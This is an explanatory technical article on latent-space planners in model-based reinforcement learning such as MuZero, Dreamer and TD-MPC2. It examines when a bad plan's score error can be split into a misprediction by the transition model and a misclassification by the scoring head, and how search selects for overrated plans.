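# Whether Prediction Errors and Classification Errors Can Be Told Apart in Planners That Work in a Learned Latent Space

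## How latent planners choose actions, and two ways they can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system called an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict where an action would lead. Older models mostly predicted things a person could check, such as the next frame of a video game or the true state of the environment. Many current models instead predict a latent state, which is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a neural network produces to summarise a situation. Training determines what these numbers represent. A latent planner is an agent that chooses its actions by predicting latent states and scoring them.

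A latent planner can pick a bad plan because it predicted the wrong outcome, or because it predicted the right outcome but scored it wrongly. These errors are easy to tell apart in some systems and hard in others, depending on how the system's parts fit together.

### The parts of a latent planner

An encoder turns real observations (camera images, joint angles, a board position) into a latent state. A transition model takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. A scoring head computes a score from a latent state. The score may be a reward, which is the immediate payoff, or a value, which is the total reward expected from that point on. In some planners it is a distance to a goal. To evaluate a plan, the agent encodes the present situation and applies the transition model once for each planned action, producing a sequence of latent states called a rollout. It then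 adds up the scores.

Only the first vector in a rollout is an encoded latent, which the encoder computes from real observations of the situation it describes. Every later vector is a predicted latent, which the transition model produces without observing the outcome. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) labels each vector with two indices, one for the real time step at which encoding took place and one for the number of model steps since then. A count of zero means an encoded latent, and a count of three means a prediction three actions ahead. The scoring head receives only the vector, without these indices, and returns a number.

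### One decision in three designs

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and plans by tree search. Before each move in Go, the encoder turns the board into a latent state, which becomes the root of a tree. The search then runs a series of simulations from the root. At every node, a simulation takes the move with the best combination of estimated value, probability under a learned policy, and few earlier visits. When it reaches a move that the search has not tried before, the transition model produces a new latent state, and a value head estimates how the game will go from there. That estimate updates the averages for the moves along the path. After 800 simulations (50 in Atari), MuZero samples its actual move according to how often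 the search visited each option at the root.

Below the root, the planner works with vectors rather than board positions, and the paper describes the internal state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The same function returns both the next latent state and the reward for the step, so the architecture does not fully separate prediction from scoring.

Dreamer, also from DeepMind, looks ahead during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version. Training starts from latent states that the encoder computed from recorded experience. An actor network proposes an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and this repeats over a horizon of 16 steps. A reward head scores the predicted latents, and a value network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the horizon. Training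 then makes an action more probable if it led to a higher total than the critic's estimate. To act in its environment, the agent encodes what it observes and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Dreamer is therefore a planner only in a loose sense, but its choices still depend on scores of predicted latents. An error in those rollouts affects the decision through the actor, which may have learned from it long before.

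The pattern has held as the models have grown. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, in which a reward head and a value head annotate imagined rollouts of the game Minecraft. The resulting policy obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practicing in the game itself.

TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, searches afresh at every time step. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, have the planner draw 512 candidate sequences of three actions each, a few of them from a learned policy and the rest from a bell-shaped distribution over actions. It rolls out each sequence in latent space and scores it as

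J = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

Here z₀ is the encoded latent, z₁ to z₃ are predicted latents, the a's are actions, R is the reward head, Q is the value head, and γ is a discount slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The planner shifts its distribution towards the 64 best sequences and draws again, usually for six rounds. It then executes only the first action, observes the result and starts over. Three of the four terms in J are computed from predicted latents, which the planner has not checked against observations.

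How much these scores matter depends on the task. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, compared full TD-MPC2 with its learned policy acting alone. On DMControl, a collection of simulated control tasks, switching off the search lowered the average return from 820 to 560. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, it lowered the success rate only from 84 to 82 per cent.

### Misprediction and misclassification in a readable state

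Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its model predicts the state as a short, readable list of the cup's height, its tilt, and the surface it rests on. A scoring function takes this list and returns "on the shelf" or "not on the shelf". The robot carries out a plan that scored "on the shelf", but the cup ends up on the floor.

The list may have represented the cup as upright and resting on the shelf. The scoring function labelled that state correctly, but the robot released the cup too near the edge, so the state never occurred. This is a misprediction, meaning that the model predicts a different outcome from the one the plan would produce.

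Or perhaps the list had the cup on its side on the floor, at height zero. That is what happened, but the scoring function labelled it "on the shelf". This is a misclassification, because the model represents the outcome correctly but the scoring function labels it wrongly.

Someone watching the robot can't tell the two cases apart, because the plan, the score and the broken cup are the same in both. An engineer can identify the error in seconds by reading the predicted state in the log. This works because the engineer knows what the entries mean and can judge, without using the scoring function, whether they describe a cup on a shelf.

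Both errors can also occur in the same plan and cancel out. If the model wrongly predicts that a sound plan will drop the cup, and the scoring function wrongly labels the fallen cup "on the shelf", the plan still gets the correct score. A correct score is therefore weak evidence that either part works. Some inaccurate predictions also don't matter, because a cup that lands two centimetres to the left of the predicted spot is still on the shelf.

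The "concept" is the property that the score should track, which here is being on the shelf. In most experiments it is the environment's own reward, such as the points in an Atari game or the result of a game of Go. Hansen and colleagues suggest reading reward more broadly, as any "metric for task completion", which would include success labels, human preferences and the distance to a goal. A reward can also fail to match what its designers want. That fault is different from both errors, because a planner that predicted and scored perfectly would still have it.

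Models that predict video come close to the readable case, because a person can watch the prediction. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave several such models 240 action trajectories from robot policies. People labelled each generated video as a success or a failure, and the study compared their labels with the outcomes in a simulator. The baseline models often showed a completed task when the grasp had failed in the simulator. No learned scoring head was used, so these errors were mispredictions, unless the labellers made mistakes.

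In the complementary test, from *GroundedDream* (2026), a learned classifier judged 500 held-out simulator videos of robot attempts and got 468 right. Of its 32 mistakes, 24 were failures labelled as successes, which make a policy look better than it is. The videos showed what had happened in the simulator, so prediction error could not have caused the mistakes. For the same reason, the 93.6 per cent accuracy may not hold for generated video, which the classifier has to judge when it supplies rewards for training.

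### The same failure in a latent state

Suppose the planner uses a vector of 512 numbers instead of the list, as TD-MPC2 does in its standard version. The plan again scores "on the shelf", the cup again lands on the floor, and the engineer again opens the log. This time, no entry is the cup's height. The scoring head is the only function in the planner that converts the vector into a result about the shelf. It would output "on the shelf" whether the vector represented a cup on the shelf or represented a fallen cup and the head misclassified it. Running the head again can't show which happened, because its accuracy is in doubt.

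*DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025), a method for improving robot skills without further practice on the robot, has this structure. It trains a success classifier on latents encoded from expert demonstrations, using the frames that people marked as successful as positive examples. It then applies the classifier to each predicted latent in imagined rollouts, a kind of input the classifier was not trained on, and uses the output as the reward. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reuses this classifier and also ends an imagined rollout once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90. A false positive then both rewards the policy and cuts off the later steps, which might have revealed the mistake.

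It is hard to tell whether the transition model was wrong by comparing its predicted latent with the encoding of the real outcome. If the two vectors were identical, the transition model would not be at fault, but in practice they differ, and the size of the difference is hard to interpret. A large difference might reflect a change in the lighting, while a small one might be all that distinguishes the shelf from the floor. Dreamer and TD-MPC2 are trained with a consistency loss, which pulls the predicted latent towards the encoded latent of the same moment, whereas MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves. Even with a consistency loss, knowing that the two latents are close on average does not tell the engineer what a particular vector represents.

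Suppose further that the scoring head gives the right answer on the encoded latent and the wrong one on the predicted latent. Engineers could explain this error in two ways, and nothing inside the planner settles which is correct. One could call it a misprediction, since the transition model produced the wrong vector. Another could say that the vector carried the information about the fall in a slightly unfamiliar form and the head failed to read it.

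Checking whether a predicted latent looks normal is not enough either. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of transition model that Dreamer uses and found that rollouts from unfamiliar starting points can drift towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. In those regions, disagreement among several separately trained predictors, the usual warning signal, falls even though the rollout has moved away from what would really happen. The evidence for the drift itself is mostly visual, and the paper presents it as an observation, not a firm result. If it holds up, a normal-looking latent may be a symptom of misprediction.

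Dreamer also trains a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images an engineer can inspect. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Dreamer's decoder is itself learned, so it may produce a wrong image from a correct latent state, or a correct image from a wrong one.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates a deeper difficulty with a toy video game. A ship fires at targets, earning 20 points for a hit in the middle of a target and 10 for any other hit. The transition model predicts each pixel of the next image from a 7-by-5-pixel patch around it, which is too small to include the approaching bullet. As a result, the model produces images of partly wrong explosions that never appear in the real game.

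Data from the game cannot determine what reward such an image should get, because the image never occurs there. Even a perfect reward function could assign any number to an impossible image and still be right about every possible one. Talvitie argues that scoring the image as a hit in the middle would serve planning best, but that score suits only this particular flawed model. Learning to predict and learning to score therefore become "inherently entangled" once the model cannot be perfect. When a latent vector does not represent any outcome, there may be no answer to whether the scoring head misjudged the outcome. A person could at least see that something had gone wrong in Talvitie's images, but this is hard to see in latent vectors.

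### What each error calls for

The distinction matters in practice because a planner that mispredicts needs more experience of what actions lead to, while one that misclassifies needs better labels or a better scoring head. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, treat both remedies as data to be bought from one budget. A transition sample records a state, an action and the state that followed, while a reward sample records a state, an action and the reward. Reward samples typically cost more, since they may require a human rater or an expert. In the synthetic environment where the team measured both errors, the reward error fell far faster with added data than the prediction error.

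For a simulated robot, DiWA learned its transition model from six hours of unlabelled play, about 500,000 transitions, while its task-specific data consisted of 50 demonstrations per skill. If the cup fell because of a misprediction, it makes sense to collect more play data. If it fell because of a misclassification, another six hours of play might well make the predicted fall more accurate, but the classifier could still label it a success.

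## When a plan's score can be split into a prediction error and a classification error

An engineer choosing between more play data and better labels needs to know how much each error contributed to a bad score. One way to find out is to compare the planner's score with the score its head would give to what really happened, and then compare both with the correct score.

### An identity with two terms

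Consider a plan of H actions. The transition model produces a predicted latent z_H for the moment after the last action, and the scoring head r gives it the score r(z_H). The robot then carries out the plan, and the world ends up in a state s_H. The encoder h observes that state and returns the encoded latent h(s_H). The correct label is c(s_H), which for the cup is 1 on the shelf and 0 anywhere else. The error in the score is r(z_H) − c(s_H). Subtracting r(h(s_H)) and adding it back changes nothing, which gives

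r(z_H) − c(s_H) = [r(z_H) − r(h(s_H))] + [r(h(s_H)) − c(s_H)]

The first bracket is the prediction term, the change in score from using the predicted latent in place of the encoding of the real outcome. The second bracket is the classification term, the head's error on that encoding.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any encoder, transition model and head, however inaccurate. Where a planner adds up several scores, as TD-MPC2 does, the identity applies to each score. For a value head, c is the true expected reward from s_H onwards, which engineers can only estimate from the rewards the agent later received.

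*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the error with a similar split. It assumes the head is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance between two latents. The prediction term is then at most L times the distance between z_H and h(s_H), and the head's own error is added to it. The prediction part can grow faster with plan length. In the simplest case, each step adds the same small error to the latent, so the latent is off by one unit after one step, two after two, and so on. Summed over a plan, this comes to 6 units for the three predicted latents in TD-MPC2's plans and 136 for Dreamer's 16 steps, while the head's own error is counted only 3 and 16 times. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

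Computing either term requires knowing the real outcome. TD-MPC2 executes only the first action of the plan it chooses, so even that plan may never reach the end that the planner scored. Researchers with a simulator can observe the missing outcomes by resetting it and executing the rejected plans too. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) did this with 300 candidate action sequences from each starting point.

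### Errors that the terms miss or misplace

The prediction term is the difference between two scores, so it does not register an error in the latent state that leaves the score unchanged. Engineers would often want this, for example when the cup lands two centimetres to the left of the predicted spot. But two errors that cancel can also go undetected. For the sound plan, the model wrongly predicted that the cup would fall, and the scoring function labelled that predicted fall "on the shelf". If the function also gives 1 to the real, upright cup, both terms are zero even though both parts of the planner made a mistake. The classification term measures the scoring function's error only on the outcome that occurred, so it does not include the mislabelled fall.

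*VPFlow* (2026) shows that a predicted latent can be far from the encoded one without affecting the score. It compares two transition models on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze using camera images. One model is trained to predict the next latent state, and the other is trained to predict only that state's value. The value-trained model's predictions left the region where encoded latents lie, and they were further from the encoded latents of the same moment than the other model's predictions were. However, they were closer in value, and the robot could still reach its goal. The value-trained model is therefore the better predictor by the prediction term, but probably not the better predictor of where the robot will be in the maze.

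TD-MPC2 shows a hint of the same thing. Across 30 control tasks, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found no correlation between the agent's reward and the consistency of its 30-step latent rollouts (rank correlation −0.11). One explanation in the paper is that the value and policy networks compensate for errors in the transition model. But TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so poor 30-step rollouts may not have affected its choices.

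A predicted latent may also match no real state, as with Talvitie's impossible explosions. Chance can produce such latents even in a well-trained model. Suppose a slippery cup stays on the shelf half the time and falls half the time, and the encoder represents the two outcomes as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a deterministic model's consistency loss is a squared distance, its best single prediction is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which is the encoding of neither outcome. A head that scores this latent 0.5 has the odds exactly right. When the cup then falls, and the head correctly gives the fallen cup 0, the identity gives a prediction error of 0.5 that is due only to chance. Repeating the same plan many times would average out the effect of chance, if the situation can be repeated.

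Predicting one possible outcome instead of an average can miss a plan's risk. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), an agent must choose between crossing ice and taking a detour. A planner that uses a single predicted future ranks the crossing first, while one that averages over several sampled futures, in some of which the ice breaks, ranks the detour first. The single future could be possible and correctly scored. If the agent then happens to get across, the prediction and classification errors may both be close to zero even though the plan was bad.

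The split can also count information missing from the encoding as a prediction or classification error. If the camera does not show that the cup is wet, the encoder represents a dry cup. The transition model then correctly predicts where a dry cup would go, but the wet one slides off the shelf. The identity puts the whole error in the prediction term, even though training the transition model further won't help while the latent state contains nothing about wetness. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) therefore gives the encoding of the starting state a separate term in an error bound, as part of a method for testing trained models. Similarly, if h(s_H), at the end of the plan, leaves out the cup's tilt, no head could tell a standing cup from a leaning one, but the error is still counted in the classification term.

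### Two heads that choose the same plans

Suppose a plan scores 0.9 and the cup falls, so the correct label is 0 and the total error is 0.9. Head A gives the encoded outcome a score of 0.2. The prediction term is then 0.7 and the classification term is 0.2, so the engineer would collect more play data. If head B gives the same encoded outcome 0.8, the terms are 0.1 and 0.8, and the engineer would check the labels instead.

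Suppose that A and B agree on every predicted latent. Both heads then give every plan the same score, so the robot makes the same move with either one. The planning therefore gives no reason to prefer one diagnosis over the other. The error terms are still definite for any particular head, because the engineer can run it on the encoded outcome. But the resulting number describes the head's response to a vector that had no part in choosing the plan.

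This can happen only if predicted and encoded latents occupy separate regions and no training signal ties them together at that point. If z_H and h(s_H) were the same vector, both heads would have to give it 0.9, and the whole error would be a classification error. The heads also couldn't differ much if the training data contained this fallen cup with its correct label, because training would push both towards 0 on its encoding. They can differ most on outcomes unlike anything in the data.

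Planners apply the head to encoded latents only when the outcome of one plan becomes the start of the next. A head that takes only the state as input adds the same amount to the score of every plan from that start, so A and B still rank the plans the same way. TD-MPC2's reward head also takes the action as input, so two such heads could score the first action from that state differently.

The closer the predicted latent is to the encoded outcome, the fewer ways there are to split the error between prediction and classification. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the head's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the predicted latent lies 0.05 from the encoded outcome, the prediction term is at most 0.1, so at least 0.8 of the error comes from classification. At a distance of 0.5, the prediction term can be as large as 1, which allows both of the diagnoses above. However, it is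 hard to establish a limit on how quickly a trained neural network's output changes.

A second argument keeps every score the same but changes what the predicted latents mean. In its example, each latent state has two entries. The first is +1 for a standing cup and −1 for a fallen cup, in both encoded and predicted latents. The second is 0 in encoded latents and 1 in predicted ones, so the two groups never overlap. The planner predicts (+1, 1), the head scores this as "on the shelf", and the cup falls. Anyone who knows this code will call the error a misprediction.

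Suppose we next flip the sign of the first entry in every predicted latent, and alter the transition model and the head so that they undo the flip whenever the second entry is 1. All the scores stay the same, so the planner behaves as before. But the prediction for the same plan is now (−1, 1), which describes a fallen cup in the encoder's code, and the head scores it "on the shelf", so the misprediction has become a misclassification. The same construction works for any reversible relabelling φ of the predicted latents. If f is the old transition model and r is the old head, the new transition model takes a relabelled latent z and an action a to φ(f(φ⁻¹(z), a)), and the new head returns r(φ⁻¹(z)). The first step starts from an encoded latent, so only its result needs relabelling.

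*Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) proves that planning is unchanged if every latent is multiplied by the same invertible matrix and the encoder, transition model and heads are adjusted to match. Both terms of the split also keep their values, because the predicted and encoded latents are transformed in the same way. The distances between latents can change, though. In the paper's example, doubling one of two coordinates changes the distances between three points from 1, 1 and √2 to 2, 1 and √5. Prediction error measured as a distance between latents therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

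### Models that agree on value and disagree on dynamics

Some planners leave the predicted latents free by design, because a model can support good decisions without describing the world correctly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, a standard tool for computing values one step at a time. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives each state a number, the operator is

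T_π v(s) = E[reward(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that the policy picks in state s, S′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and E is the average over chance. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets.

Enlarging the sets of policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a theorem in the paper implies that four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions leave up to 200 dimensions of freedom in the transition probabilities, while the same policies with ten independent functions leave none.

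*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. Only the true value functions have to match, not the results for arbitrarily chosen functions. Even when the set contains every possible policy, many different models can meet this requirement, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment.

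Suppose the action "place" puts a cup at the left end of a shelf, and "drop" puts it on the floor. The model is right about "drop", but predicts that "place" puts the cup at the right end. Placing gives a reward of 1, dropping gives 0, and the episode then ends. A policy that places the cup with probability p earns an average reward of p in both the environment and the model, so the model is proper value equivalent for all policies. It is not value equivalent for all functions, because a function equal to 1 at the left end and 0 everywhere else is 1 after "place" in the environment but 0 in the model. The model's mistake doesn't matter if the concept is "on the shelf", but if someone later changes the concept to "at the left end", the model will mispredict it every time the cup is placed.

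In the 2021 paper, an agent followed an optimal policy through a randomly chosen proper value equivalent model of a four-room grid world. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy had the correct value in the model because the errors in individual steps balanced out. In such a model, it makes little sense to ask which real position a predicted state stands for.

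A model is guaranteed to yield optimal plans only if its values are right for all deterministic policies, and MuZero's training does not ensure this. Grimm and colleagues proved, under a smoothness assumption, that MuZero's loss limits the proper value equivalence error only for the policy that generated the data. Search also explores moves that this policy would rarely make, and the proof does not cover the model's values for those moves, let alone its dynamics. Adding the values of earlier policies to the loss raised MuZero's median Atari score somewhat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that nothing in value-only training keeps a model accurate once the policy drifts.

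Chance also complicates the split. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next state is worth 0 or 1. A model that samples heads and tails with the correct odds has an average squared error of 0.5 when training compares its samples with independent real tosses. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, so training favours the wrong model. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero-style losses have this bias when the model samples its predictions, and derived a correction for the model's part of it. They also showed that the value function can be wrong even when the model is perfect, which is a classification error without a prediction error. This happens because training sometimes pairs a predicted head with a real tail, which pulls their values towards each other.

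MuZero's own transition model is deterministic, which avoids the bias. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can be enough for correct values in a random environment. In the coin example, however, such a model would get the value right by producing a latent state with a value of 0.5, which neither real outcome has.

### What each training loss ties down

How freely predicted latents can be relabelled depends on what training penalises. The table compares four planners with joint-embedding models, which learn to predict latent states without rewards.

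| Design | What training asks the model to predict | What ties predicted latents to encoded ones | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Only the shared targets for these three | Any relabelling of predicted latents that the later steps and heads can undo |
| EfficientZero | Reward, value, policy and the next latent | A consistency loss, computed after a further network | Differences which that network removes |
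| Dreamer | Observations, reward and whether the episode continues | A penalty on the gap between predicted and encoded latents, with no effect below a threshold | Gaps below the threshold |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value and the next latent | A consistency loss on the latents themselves | Details that the encoder leaves out |
| Joint-embedding models | The next latent only | The latent prediction loss itself | Whether the latents suit the task that the planner has to score |

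Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero by starting from a recorded position, applying the transition model for five steps, and penalising errors in reward, value and policy at each step. The same recorded position can be the starting point in one training example and the third step of a rollout in another. Its encoded and predicted latents then have similar value targets, so training makes their scores more alike, even though the vectors can still differ. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the vectors often do differ.

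EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that learned Atari games from two hours of play each. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewards and values give the transition model too little training signal because each is a single number, whereas the encoding of the next observation supplies at least a few hundred. EfficientZero therefore uses a consistency loss that trains the model to predict latents close to the encoded ones for five steps ahead. The loss compares the latents after passing both through another network, called a projector, so it ignores any differences that the projector discards.

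Dreamer trains its decoder and reward head on encoded latents. Its encoder and transition model both output probabilities over possible latent codes, and a penalty pulls the two together. Hafner and colleagues switch this penalty off once the gap falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). If the encoder gave one code a probability of 1, the penalty would stop once the transition model gave that code a probability of about 37 per cent, so rollouts could still often contain other codes.

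How easily the two errors can be told apart also depends on which latents the head trains on. TD-MPC2 trains its reward and value heads on predicted latents. *HaM-World* (2026), which describes a related planner, explains that it trains its reward head this way because the planner scores predicted latents when it chooses actions. The reward target is the real reward, so the loss depends on the total error r(z) − c(s), not on how that total divides between the two terms. The head can therefore learn to compensate for a consistent prediction error. If the transition model always represents a certain kind of fallen cup as standing with a slight tilt, the head can learn that a slight tilt means "not on the shelf". This improves the plans but makes it harder to tell which error caused a bad score.

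Dreamer's critic also learns mostly on predicted latents, but its targets there come from the reward head and the critic itself, so no real outcome corrects it. A smaller part of its training uses recorded experience, with less than a third of the weight.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes what an encoder would learn if each kind of training fully succeeded. It calls a representation self-predictive if the latent state and the chosen action are enough to predict both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state, so that knowing the full history of observations would improve neither prediction. EfficientZero and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, are trained to meet both conditions. Models that reconstruct observations, such as Dreamer, are trained to meet a stronger condition, because their latents must also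 predict what the agent will see. MuZero's losses cover reward and value but not the next latent, and the paper lists MuZero's type of representation as "unknown".

If the two conditions hold for one step, they hold for any number of steps. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained model would then predict exactly the latent that the encoder later computes. Heads A and B would have to give the same output for that latent, and any error left in the score would be misclassification, though real training only approximates this case.

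Self-prediction can also hide some prediction errors. A self-predictive encoder may give two outcomes the same latent if they lead to the same rewards and the same later latents. If the left and right ends of the shelf share one vector, a model that expects the wrong end makes no error detectable in latent space. Misprediction then means predicting the wrong group of outcomes, where the rewards determine the groups.

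A small prediction term indicates a good model only if the latents carry information about the world. If an encoder turns every observation into the same vector, the latents carry none, yet the next latent is perfectly predictable. The prediction term is then always zero, and the classification term contains the entire error.

Most designs guard against this collapse by treating the encoded latent as a fixed target, so that training adjusts the prediction, not the target. Ni and colleagues proved that this prevents collapse in a simplified linear model. In their experiments with 50-dimensional latents, encoders without the fixed target collapsed into far fewer dimensions. They also proved that correct values and correct latent prediction together determine the expected reward, because the expected reward equals the current value minus the discounted best value expected one step later. A consistency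 loss therefore helps to constrain the reward as well as the latent.

Joint-embedding planners often have no trained scoring head. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* builds on such a planner, which scores a plan by the distance between the plan's predicted latent and the encoding of a goal image. The classification term then measures how poorly this distance reflects real progress towards the goal. A model could predict every latent perfectly and still score plans badly if its encoder stretched some directions in latent space and squeezed others.

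*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, one joint-embedding method recovers the true variables of the environment up to a linear transformation. Each learned variable can still be a mixture of several true ones, as *DSReg* (2026) points out. A rotation preserves all distances, so the planner's scores would be correct, but a general linear transformation can change the distances. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to the transition model. When the true dynamics are linear and the recorded actions vary enough in every direction, a perfectly trained model recovers both the state and the average effect of each action, up to a rotation or reflection.

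### Separability depends on where the rollout goes

All of these losses are computed on recorded data, so prediction and classification errors can be clearly separable in one part of a planner's latent space and inseparable in another. How separable they are depends on the losses and on the region that a rollout visits.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured how much prediction error affected a head's estimates in two trained versions of a latent world model. The head was trained on encoded latents to estimate how many frames apart two states were. In the first version, which had a one-step prediction error of 0.116, the head was off by an average of 12.47 frames with encoded latents and 12.86 with predicted ones, so almost all of the error was present without prediction. In the second version, which had a one-step prediction error of 0.410, the head's average error rose from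 10.37 frames with encoded latents to 18.04 with predicted ones.

The remedy was to train the head on both kinds of latent. On the second version, its errors fell to 7.37 frames with encoded latents and 8.21 with predicted ones. The extra error from using predictions shrank from 7.67 frames to 0.84 because the head's training changed, not the predictions. An engineer who had responded to the large gap by collecting more transition data would have been working on the wrong part, or at least the one that takes more resources to fix.

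The choice of training data can matter as much as the loss. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, training on Reacher, a simulated arm, recovered the arm's true state when the data covered its positions evenly. Training failed to do so when the data came from a policy pursuing a goal, because that policy kept to a narrow range of positions. An agent that has become good at its task collects this kind of data.

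## How search selects for each kind of error

Testing a model on recorded data measures its average error. But a robot carries out the plan that scored highest among the hundreds the planner considered, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Errors in chosen plans therefore tend to be larger than errors in a test set, and most of them make the plan look better than it is.

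### Why the best-scoring plan usually disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2020) reproduces their example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, with three equally good options whose estimation errors are normally distributed and average zero. The highest estimate is still 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, because the largest of three random errors is usually positive. With 30 options the excess is about 2 standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. TD-MPC2 considers 512 candidates per round, which is between these two option counts.

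When all options are equally good, the bias comes from selection alone, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) points out. A trained planner can also be optimistic for other reasons. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted for their executed plans with the returns they received. With ten-step plans, every planner overestimated the return by about 2, whether it searched by random sampling or by following gradients. Some optimism was expected, because training had fitted the value head to the upper part of the range of returns. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the search caused the optimism.

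### The largest possible loss

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, proved a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting its model. They score plans by cost, so lower is better, and an underestimated cost means an overrated plan. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. Let g be the largest difference between the two, in either direction, over all the plans considered. If û is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and u* the plan with the lowest true cost, then

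D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2g

The true cost of the chosen plan is at most g above its predicted cost, so D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g. The planner chose û, so D̂(û) ≤ D̂(u*). The predicted cost of the best plan is at most g above its true cost, so D̂(u*) ≤ D(u*) + g. Together, these inequalities give D(û) ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

A planner can lose twice the model's prediction error. Suppose a good plan has a true cost of 2 and a bad one has a true cost of 6, but the model predicts 4 for both. Each prediction is off by 2, and a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the bad plan loses 4.

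The loss is often much smaller than the bound. If the model overestimates every cost by 5, then g is 5, but the planner loses nothing because the ranking is still right. Only differences in error between plans can change the choice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* split the latent error into a shift shared by all candidate plans from the same start and a part specific to each plan. The shared shift made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task tested. But in six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part improved the ranking more than correcting the shared shift did, even though it left more error in the latents.

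The theorem does not identify the source of the gap. You et al. define the true cost as the latent distance between the encoded real outcome and the encoded goal, so g includes prediction error but not error from a distance that misjudges the task. But the proof never uses this definition, so D could also be the real cost of the task. The gap would then include both errors, and the limit would be the same whichever produced it.

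Either kind of error can make a planner's scores unreliable in practice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* scored the same candidate plans twice, once on predicted latents and once on encodings of the real outcomes. On PushT, where a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, using real outcomes raised one model's rank correlation between score and physical result from 0.19 to 0.63, so prediction errors had hidden much of the correct ordering of the plans. On Cube, where the goal is a block's position, both correlations were close to zero, so the scores were uninformative even without prediction.

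### Holes in the predicted cost

You and colleagues call a bad plan with a deceptively low predicted cost a hole. The depth of the deepest hole is the largest amount by which any predicted cost falls short of the true one. The same reasoning as before gives a more detailed bound:

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ [D̂(u*) − D(u*)] + hole depth

Overestimating the cost of a bad plan does no harm, because the planner would have rejected that plan anyway. Underestimating its cost can make the planner choose it. Overestimates do matter at the best plan. You and colleagues conclude that only underestimates matter, but the bracketed term in their own bound is the overestimate at the best plan. If the model wrongly predicts that the only good plan will drop the cup, the robot will do something worse. This exception matters less when there are many good plans, since the model would have to overestimate the cost of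 all of them. By contrast, underestimating the cost of a single bad plan can be enough to spoil the choice.

The average error on the training data does not limit how far a model can underestimate the cost of a particular action sequence. It does limit the average error the search meets within the situations the data cover. If the search visits no situation more than 50 times as often as it occurs in the data, the mean squared error it meets is at most 50 times the value on the training data. This limit does not apply outside the data, where a model that is exactly right about every recorded transition could still predict any cost for an action sequence that nobody has tried.

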